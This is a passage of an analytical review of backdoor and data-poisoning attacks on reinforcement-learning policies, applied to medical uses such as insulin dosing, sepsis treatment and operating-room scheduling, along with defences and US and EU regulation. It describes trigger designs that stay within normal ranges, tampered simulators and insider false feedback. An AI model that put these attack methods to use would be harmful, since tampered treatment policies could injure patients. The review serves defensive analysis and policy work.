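An attacker may not need access to the dataset. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that learn by playing against an outside supplier's software. The supplier controls only its own program's moves, which are all legal, and cannot see or change the other player's rewards or internal settings. According to the summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, the trigger worked more than 90 per cent of the time at best and cut returns by 80 per cent when 3 per cent of the training data was corrupted.

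Those are the best results for the attacker. The 2025 version tested two-player Atari games in 12 combinations of game, algorithm and network, with success rates from 31 to 91 per cent. In the Boxing game with the highest success rate, the return fell by 84 per cent when the trigger was present for 30 per cent of the playing time, but by only 9 per cent when it was present for 5 per cent. The attack was also not always well hidden. In one version of Pong, the score without the trigger fell from 18.9 to 15.3, although a developer with no clean policy for comparison might not notice.

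Attackers can also plant backdoors through simulators. Rathbun, Lin and Oprea (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, assume a malicious developer who changes how a simulated world responds to actions but cannot see or alter the rewards. They report that this can match or exceed the success of earlier attacks, and they demonstrated the result on a small wheeled robot. *SleeperNets* (2024) reports success with less than 0.05 per cent of the training data altered, in tasks that include robot navigation and share trading. However, its attacker can watch completed training episodes before deciding what to change, which someone tampering with a file of old hospital records cannot do.

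### What would carry over to medicine

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no test of a backdoor in a treatment policy, on clinical records or simulated patients. The searches did not cover PubMed, so a medical journal may have published one. Lobo's experiments on simulated HIV and cancer patients altered evaluation data rather than planting a trigger in a policy. The risk to patients is therefore an inference from experiments with robots, games and driving. Success also varies between tasks. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* reached a 100 per cent attack success rate in most of its seven environments, but not in a motorway-merging task or a cyber-defence simulation.

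Dependence on shared data clearly carries over, since most of the studies in Frost's review used MIMIC. An attacker would struggle to change the original database, but research groups also share processed versions, in which someone has already selected the patients, filled in missing values and calculated the rewards. A change to one of these files could affect every study that reused it. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers an attacker in this position, a malicious data provider or processor who needs no knowledge of the field.

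Tampered simulators pose a similar risk. An altered copy of the insulin simulator Simglucose could teach a policy the wrong model of how patients respond to insulin. Because Simglucose is open-source, users can compare their copy's code with the official release, which is harder to do with a commercial simulator.

An attacker also has to produce the trigger at the bedside. A robot's sensors deliver a full set of readings at every step, while hospital measurements arrive irregularly and researchers often average them. A combination of three unusual readings may disappear in a four-hour average or when one laboratory result is missing. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) makes the related point that an attacker can influence only some of a real robot's inputs. Similarly, someone who could falsify a patient's glucose reading might have no way to change their age, weight or lactate.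 Sepsis patients in the AI Clinician's data had at most 18 decisions each, so a trigger at every tenth decision could appear only once or twice per patient.

An attacker who controls the glucose sensor can already cause an overdose by sending a false reading of 400 mg/dL. A backdoor would let that attacker use a less suspicious reading. The triggers in *BAFFLE* and *CS-GBA* stayed within the normal range of each measurement, so a check for impossible values would not catch them. For the same reason, a patient's real readings might match the trigger by chance and lead to the harmful dose.

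The AI Clinician chooses among only 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. This limits how harmful a dose can be, but also makes a harmful choice look ordinary. Withholding vasopressors from a patient with very low blood pressure could be fatal, yet clinicians in Festor's study often withheld them, so an auditor would find it difficult to tell a planted rule from normal practice.

Clinician review would stop some backdoored doses. The doctors in the RL-DITR trial, for example, would presumably have noticed 40 units in place of 4, but they might have accepted 7, especially if the program's earlier advice had been good. The same backdoor would be more dangerous in an insulin pump, because nobody reviews its individual doses.

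### Tracing and screening the data

The most direct defence is to know where the data came from and who has changed them. In *dataRLsec*, Pandian and Kshetri (2026) discuss falsified medical data and propose checking datasets with a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one record produces a different code, so a hospital can publish the code for its dataset and researchers can check that their copy produces the same one.

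A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since someone calculated the hash, but not that the records were genuine at that time, so it offers no protection against an insider who altered them first. Legitimate processing also changes the hash, so a research group would need to record a new hash for each version of the file, along with the program that produced that version. A stronger check would be to rebuild the processed dataset from the original records and compare it with the existing one.

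Screening for suspicious records has worked poorly so far. Gong's team tried two standard detectors and reported average F1 scores of 0.12, 0.07, 0.21 and 0.34 in the four tasks. The F1 score combines the share of altered records that a detector finds with the share of the records it flags that are actually altered, and a perfect detector scores 1. When a tenth of the records are altered, flagging every record scores 0.18, which is higher than the detectors' average in two of the four tasks.

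Further training on clean data did not reliably remove the backdoors either. In Gong's experiments, it changed performance under the trigger by −0.9 to +8.1 per cent. In one of the Atari games, 128,000 more steps of play against normal opponents reduced the trigger's success rate only from 83.2 to 69.5 per cent.

Some training methods are designed to tolerate corrupted data, including the two from 2025 described in the previous section. Researchers usually judge these methods by the policy's return in normal conditions, which a backdoored policy can also achieve. To show that the methods remove backdoors, researchers would have to plant triggers in the training data and test the policy with those triggers present. *PNAct* (2025) describes backdoor attacks on policies trained under a safety limit, so such training is not a complete defense either.

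### Certified limits on the damage

A *certified defence* comes with a proof that alterations below a certain size can do no more than a stated amount of damage. COPA, which Wu and colleagues published in 2022, divides the training data into parts, trains a separate policy on each part and lets the policies vote. If each patient's records go to only one part, altering one patient's records can change only one vote. Suppose 40 of 50 policies vote for 2 units of insulin and 10 vote for 5 units. Altering the records of 14 patients could narrow the vote to 26 against 24, but the recommended dose would still be 2 units.

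COPA can also certify a minimum return, but it does so by searching every possible course of events, so it works only for problems with a fixed list of actions and no randomness. Patients do not respond to treatment so predictably. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed both restrictions by adding random noise during training, which limits the influence of any one record. If J is the expected return of the policy trained on clean data and b is the highest possible return, the policy trained on altered data achieves at least

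$$e^{-\varepsilon}\,(J-b\,\delta).$$

The numbers ε and δ measure how far the permitted alterations can shift the result of training, and the guarantee weakens as the number of permitted alterations grows. For example, if the return were time in range and J = 70 per cent, b = 100 per cent, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the guaranteed minimum would be about 42 per cent.

In the Atari game Freeway, this method certified that the agent would keep more than half its return with 7.17 per cent of the recorded games altered, against 0.008 per cent for COPA. The comparison is hard to interpret, because 0.008 per cent of the 976 games in the dataset is less than one game. COPA also certified only the first 400 of each game's 2,000 steps. Even without an attack, the highest noise level reduced one algorithm's average score in Breakout, another Atari game, from 385 to 268.

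A guaranteed average return does little to rule out a backdoor. If a trigger affects one patient in 1,000 and reduces that patient's time in range from 70 per cent to zero, the average across all patients falls only to 69.93 per cent. The method's second guarantee is more relevant because it covers single decisions. In a given state, including one that contains a trigger, the policy is guaranteed to choose the action it would have chosen after training on clean data.

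This second guarantee holds only against small changes. At the highest noise level in Freeway, it tolerated an average of up to 160 altered records out of 2 million, while an attacker able to alter 5 per cent of the records could change 100,000. It did better when it counted whole games, tolerating 102 out of 976. In a medical dataset, the equivalent of a game is one patient's course of treatment. A certificate of this kind might therefore help if someone had completely falsified the records of a few patients, but not if they had made small changes to nearly everyone's.

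### What a dose cap can and cannot do

A run-time filter does not need to know whether the policy has a backdoor. The simplest version is a cap on the insulin rate. Suppose a patient with a glucose of 140 mg/dL needs 1 unit an hour to stay there, and each extra unit eventually lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL. A backdoored policy asks for 3 units an hour whenever the trigger is present. If the trigger lasts an hour, she receives 2 extra units, and her glucose falls to

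$$140-2\times 50=40\ \text{mg/dL},$$

which is life-threatening. With a cap of 2 units an hour, she receives only 1 extra unit and her glucose falls to 90, which is safe. But if the trigger lasts two hours, the capped pump also delivers 2 extra units, and she reaches 40 after all.

A second limit on the total insulin over several hours would prevent that overdose. Neither limit would help if the backdoor stopped the insulin instead, because both only set a maximum. On the same assumptions, her glucose would rise by 50 mg/dL an hour and reach 290 mg/dL after three hours. A minimum dose would prevent this, but it could force the pump to deliver insulin when her glucose was already low.

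The cap limits the dose that reaches the patient but does not change what the policy has learned. If the hospital later raised the cap to 4 units an hour, the same trigger would again produce the full 3 units. If the pump recorded every blocked request, its developers might notice the pattern and could then retrain the policy on records whose origin they had checked.

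## Whether clinical studies and regulators consider poisoned data

A hospital can retrain a backdoored policy on clean records only if it knows which records are clean. Researchers could help by recording where their data came from and who could change them, and regulators could require manufacturers to do the same.

### A check of three papers

The table compares a study on virtual patients, a study that treated real patients, and a guide to evaluating such work. None of the three discusses data poisoning, backdoors or deliberate attacks on the data.

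| Paper | Data problems it considers | What it says about the origin of data |
|---|---|---|
| Emerson and colleagues, insulin on a simulator | Missing readings, false lows from pressure on the sensor, overestimated meals | The team generated the records with a conventional controller |
| Wang and colleagues, RL-DITR | Random noise, missing readings | Two named Shanghai hospitals, January 2013 to April 2021 |
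| Zhao, the evidence ladder | Missing data, "data corruption", changes in data quality after launch | Studies should report sites, dates, selection criteria and changes in practice |

This is a check of three papers, so it cannot show how common the omission is across the field.

The omission matters least for the simulator study, because Emerson and colleagues produced their own training data. But they propose moving to records from real patients, such as those in a public diabetes repository, and then periodically retraining the policy on data collected while it is in use. Using those records would make the policy depend on files that other people had handled. Each retraining would give anyone able to falsify a patient's readings a new chance to influence the policy.

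False data could enter RL-DITR through doctors' free-text notes as well as through glucose readings and doses. A language model called ClinicalBERT extracts 40 kinds of symptom from the notes, so a false sentence in a note could become a false symptom in the training data. Wang and colleagues report an average F1 score of 94.5 per cent for this extraction, measured on 1,000 samples from the training set. Accuracy on new notes may be lower, and the score does not measure whether the notes were true.

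Before using RL-DITR in the hospital, the team tested it by adding random noise to the data and deleting some values. These tests are useful for ordinary faults but provide little evidence about tampering, because random changes did far less damage than targeted ones in Lobo's experiments.

Zhao proposes that every study publish an "evidence card", a structured record of its data, assumptions and results. The card would include plans for responding to incidents and withdrawing a policy, which a hospital would need if it discovered tampering. It would be more useful against poisoning if it also listed who had permission to change the records and included a hash of the file. The AI Clinician's safety case has a similar gap because it left out data management.

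### Eight hypothetical attacks

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and used them to construct eight scenarios of data tampering. In one, an X-ray program learns to miss pneumonia in certain groups of patients. In another, hundreds of recruits report scripted symptoms at appointments, and these enter the health records that hospitals use to train AI. Others involve falsified records for organ transplants and for rationing intensive-care beds in a crisis.

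The scenarios are threat models, and none describes a real incident. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence in five of them as medium and in three as low. None is rated high, which would require direct support from experiments relevant to healthcare. Their estimates of how long an attack would go unnoticed, often 6 to 12 months, are expert judgements. They also prioritized studies that reported reproducible attacks, so the success rates they collected do not show how often a typical attempt would work.

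In one scenario, a hospital schedules its operating rooms with a reinforcement learning program, which learns from feedback on earlier schedules. An insider submits false feedback until the program favours particular surgeons or facilities. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that staff would take three to six months to notice, because the bias would look like an attempt to improve efficiency.

When somebody falsifies the scores that go into a reward, the reward itself may still be well designed. This has been called reward hacking, but rewriting the reward formula would not remove the false feedback.

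The attack is plausible, since Ma's team showed in 2019 that altering rewards alone can change what a policy learns. However, the main study that Abtahi and colleagues cite for the scheduling scenario is *SleeperNets*, whose attacker plants a trigger and can watch the training. The insider in their scenario uses no trigger and, under their threat model, has no access to the training system. *SleeperNets* is therefore only indirect evidence that false feedback from an ordinary employee would work.

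### Whether 100 to 500 altered samples are enough

Abtahi and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 altered samples can compromise a medical AI system, however large its training set. They give figures for six kinds of model.

| Model | Altered samples | Size of training data | Main study cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 250–500 | 1 million to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) | A 2023 language-model study |
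| Language models tuned on people's ratings | 100–250 | 1,000 to 100,000 samples | Another 2023 language-model study |
| Convolutional networks, which classify images | 100–500 | 10,000 to 1 million images | A 2019 image-classifier study |
| Vision transformers, a newer kind of image model | 200–400 | 100,000 to 1 million images | A 2018 study of neural networks |
| Language models trained jointly by several institutions | 250 | 10,000 samples per institution | The first 2023 study again |
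| Reinforcement learning | 150–300 | 10,000 to 50,000 episodes | *SleeperNets* (2024) |

Most of the evidence comes from tests of language and image models, largely on standard laboratory datasets. The claim that dataset size does not matter is based mainly on the 2019 image study and a 2025 language-model study by Souly and colleagues, neither of which tested a policy that chooses treatments.

Some of the figures also need checking against their sources. Researchers introduced vision transformers in 2020, so the 2018 study cannot have tested them. In the reinforcement learning row, 150 to 300 altered samples among 10,000 to 50,000 episodes would be 0.3 to 3 per cent, but *SleeperNets* reports less than 0.05 per cent. The two figures may count different things, such as whole episodes and single decisions, but Abtahi and colleagues do not explain the difference.

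In the offline experiments closest to treatment policies, *BAFFLE* altered 10 per cent of the records and *CS-GBA* altered 5 per cent in its main tests. In RL-DITR's dataset, 5 per cent would be about 6,000 treatment days, while 250 days would be only 0.2 per cent. A smaller attack might still succeed, but those experiments do not show that it would.

Whether more data offers protection depends on the kind of attack. Suppose the scheduling program must choose between two surgeons for each free session. It has n feedback scores for each, and surgeon A's average is higher than surgeon B's by Δ. If an insider raises some of B's scores by c points each, the number k that must change before B overtakes A is

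$$k>\frac{n\,\Delta}{c}.$$

With 200 scores each and a gap of 0.05, the insider must alter 11 scores if each alteration changes a score by one point. With 2,000 scores each, the number rises to 101. A larger dataset therefore dilutes this attack, contrary to the paper's general claim. The bound that Ma and colleagues proved for altered rewards follows the same pattern.

A small change can have a large effect in this example because a policy that always picks the higher average gives B every contested session once B's average is even slightly higher.

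If an attack's trigger never occurs in the genuine records, adding more of them provides no examples of the right action when the trigger appears, so a fixed number of altered records could be enough to plant the attacker's rule at any dataset size. But adding genuine records does help if the trigger is a combination of normal readings that occurs naturally. If it occurs once in 10,000 records, a million genuine records contain about 100 examples that contradict the planted rule, and ten million contain about 1,000.

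Abtahi and colleagues explain the constant number of altered samples by counting how often a model trains on them. If training goes through the dataset three to five times, 250 altered samples provide 750 to 1,250 exposures, however many clean samples there are. Offline reinforcement learning algorithms often draw random batches from the dataset for a set number of updates instead. Emerson and colleagues, for example, kept the length of training fixed when they varied the amount of insulin data.

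A hypothetical training run with 100,000 updates and 256 records in each batch draws 25.6 million records in total. If the dataset has one million records, the algorithm draws each about 26 times, so it draws 250 altered records about 6,400 times in total. If the dataset has ten million records, it draws the altered ones only about 640 times. A hospital should therefore not assume that a large dataset is safe, or apply the figure of 100 to 500 to a treatment policy without testing that policy.

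### An untested defence

The main defence Abtahi and colleagues propose is MEDLEY, a framework that two of them helped develop. It runs several different models on the same case, and staff investigate when the models disagree. For the scheduling program, MEDLEY would compare several optimisation algorithms, and schedulers would review the cases where the results differed.

Nobody has validated any of these arrangements, as Abtahi and colleagues state. They have not measured the amount of computing required, the number of alerts or the rate of false alarms.

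The scheduling version may also fail if all the algorithms learn from the same false feedback, because they may then all favour the same surgeon and raise no alert. The *BAFFLE* attack was effective on average across nine algorithms, so using different algorithms is not enough. At least one model should learn from data that the suspected insider could not reach.

Comparing treatment policies with each other might not reveal a backdoor. In Gottesman's sepsis study, repeating the clustering changed most of the treatment choices. If unpoisoned policies disagree that often, a backdoor that affects one decision in 1,000 would hardly change the total number of disagreements. Abtahi and colleagues suggest looking for unusual patterns instead, such as a sudden rise in disagreement about one group of patients. This might detect an attack on a particular group, but not one whose trigger could appear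 in any patient.

Some of their suggestions are easier to apply. For the scheduling program, they recommend auditing the reward, having people verify schedules and monitoring outcomes. The audit would need to compare individual feedback scores with what happened in the operating room, because inspecting only the reward formula would miss false scores. The hospital could also compare each surgeon's share of sessions before and after introducing the program.

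They also warn hospitals not to assume that a model built in-house is safe. Hospital staff can alter training data wherever the model is built, and a hospital may have fewer security specialists than a commercial supplier. The warning applies to systems like RL-DITR, which hospital researchers helped develop from their own hospitals' records.

### Learned policies in current use

How much these attacks matter in practice depends partly on whether anyone uses learned policies. RL-DITR is the clearest example of one used in a working hospital. From November 2021, Zhongshan Hospital's information system included the program, which automatically read patients' records and displayed recommended doses on the screen where doctors order insulin. Doctors could adopt or reject each recommendation. The published account covers the program's use only until the trial ended in October 2022, so it does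 not show whether the hospital still uses it.

RL-DITR's training data ended in April 2021, before the hospital began using the program. Later records from the same ward would include some doses the program had recommended. If the team retrained on those records, an earlier error or planted rule could influence the next version. Zhao asks researchers to report whether a policy's recommendations affect future training data, which would make such influence easier to trace.

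Commercial insulin systems mostly use methods other than reinforcement learning. Emerson and colleagues, citing a 2021 review, write that most hybrid closed-loop systems use PID control or model predictive control. In 2025, Niu and Lam still described the controllers in these systems as combining a model of the patient's physiology with a control algorithm.

Such a controller does not need a policy learned from a large set of past treatments, so it avoids the main way researchers have planted backdoors in learned policies. It can still give a wrong dose if somebody falsifies its settings or inputs. If engineers fit the patient model to data, altered data could also affect the model.

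None of this identifies an authorised medical device that runs a policy learned by reinforcement learning. Zhao names none and concludes that most reported progress is still far from routine use. That review covers selected research papers rather than regulators' lists of devices, so it could have missed a commercial product. Product descriptions may not show whether a device uses such a policy either, as with the iNCDSS, which is described as "AI-based".

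The evidence for learned scheduling systems in hospitals is also thin. Abtahi and colleagues write that AI agents increasingly coordinate scheduling, triage and laboratory work, and cite two sources. One is a book chapter on hospital resources. The other, *Generative Agents* (2023), studies simulated characters in a virtual town and provides no evidence about what hospitals use.

### US law and guidance

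In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues guidance that recommends ways for manufacturers to meet legal requirements, but manufacturers may meet those requirements in other ways.

The main binding rule on cybersecurity is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022. It applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Their manufacturers must have a plan to find and fix security weaknesses, supply updates and list each device's software components. The section does not mention poisoned training data.

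Niu and Lam identify two FDA guidance documents relevant to insulin systems. One covers the cybersecurity information a manufacturer should submit before selling a device, and the other covers managing weaknesses after it is on the market. The FDA also warned in 2019 about cybersecurity weaknesses in automated insulin systems. Keeping intruders out of a device protects its readings and commands but does not show that the records used to train its software were genuine.

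Abtahi and colleagues criticise the FDA for concentrating on whether a model's performance drifts over time rather than on deliberate attacks. The FDA documents on AI and medical software that they cite date from 2017, 2021 and 2023. However, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software names data poisoning as a cybersecurity threat, although a draft does not oblige manufacturers to test for it.

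Updates are especially important for a policy that keeps learning. In a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer describes how it intends to modify its software and test each change. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Abtahi and colleagues describe these plans as required, but they are voluntary. The FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled software in December 2024.

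Suppose a manufacturer retrained an insulin policy every six months under such a plan. A version with a backdoor could pass a test that checked only average time in range. The plan would offer more protection if it also required the manufacturer to trace all new records to their source, test each version on data held by someone else and keep the previous version ready for use.

Emerson and colleagues warned in 2022 that a learned insulin policy could be hard to get approved even without an attacker, especially because it acts for the patient instead of advising on a decision.

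### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data, which the article calls data poisoning.

Abtahi and colleagues write that the Act, like the EU's Medical Device Regulation, lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices. This is compatible with Article 15, which sets a goal but does not say how many altered records a system must withstand or how a developer should demonstrate that it can. But a reader of their paper could easily miss that the Act mentions poisoning. For the Act, they cite a European Parliament web page from 2023, a year before the final text became law.

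The duty does not yet apply. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. In the European Commission's original proposal, the later date was for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and the earlier date was for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage. A learned policy that decides who sees an emergency doctor first could therefore face the requirement before an insulin controller does. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include scheduling operating rooms.

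### Privacy rules and shared health data

Finding poisoned data may require a hospital to compare records from many patients or several hospitals. Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes this harder. To find fake patients, for example, a hospital would have to search for suspicious patterns across identifiable people's visits. The main restrictions come from two privacy laws, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the American health privacy law known as HIPAA.

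They also acknowledge that both laws allow some processing for healthcare operations and security. They describe the difficulty as practical rather than an absolute legal barrier, and do not present their interpretation as legal advice. A hospital could set up a formal monitoring programme with a documented purpose. Checking a file's hash is even simpler because nobody has to read a patient's record.

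The European Health Data Space, a binding EU regulation, is intended to connect health data from 27 countries and about 450 million people. Abtahi and colleagues warn that a weakness in one country could affect models trained on data from many. Shared data could also help detect poisoning, because researchers could compare a suspicious pattern in one country with records from the others. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed measures. The regulation's data-quality rules already include an examination for bias, and Abtahi's team recommends extending it to deliberate manipulation.
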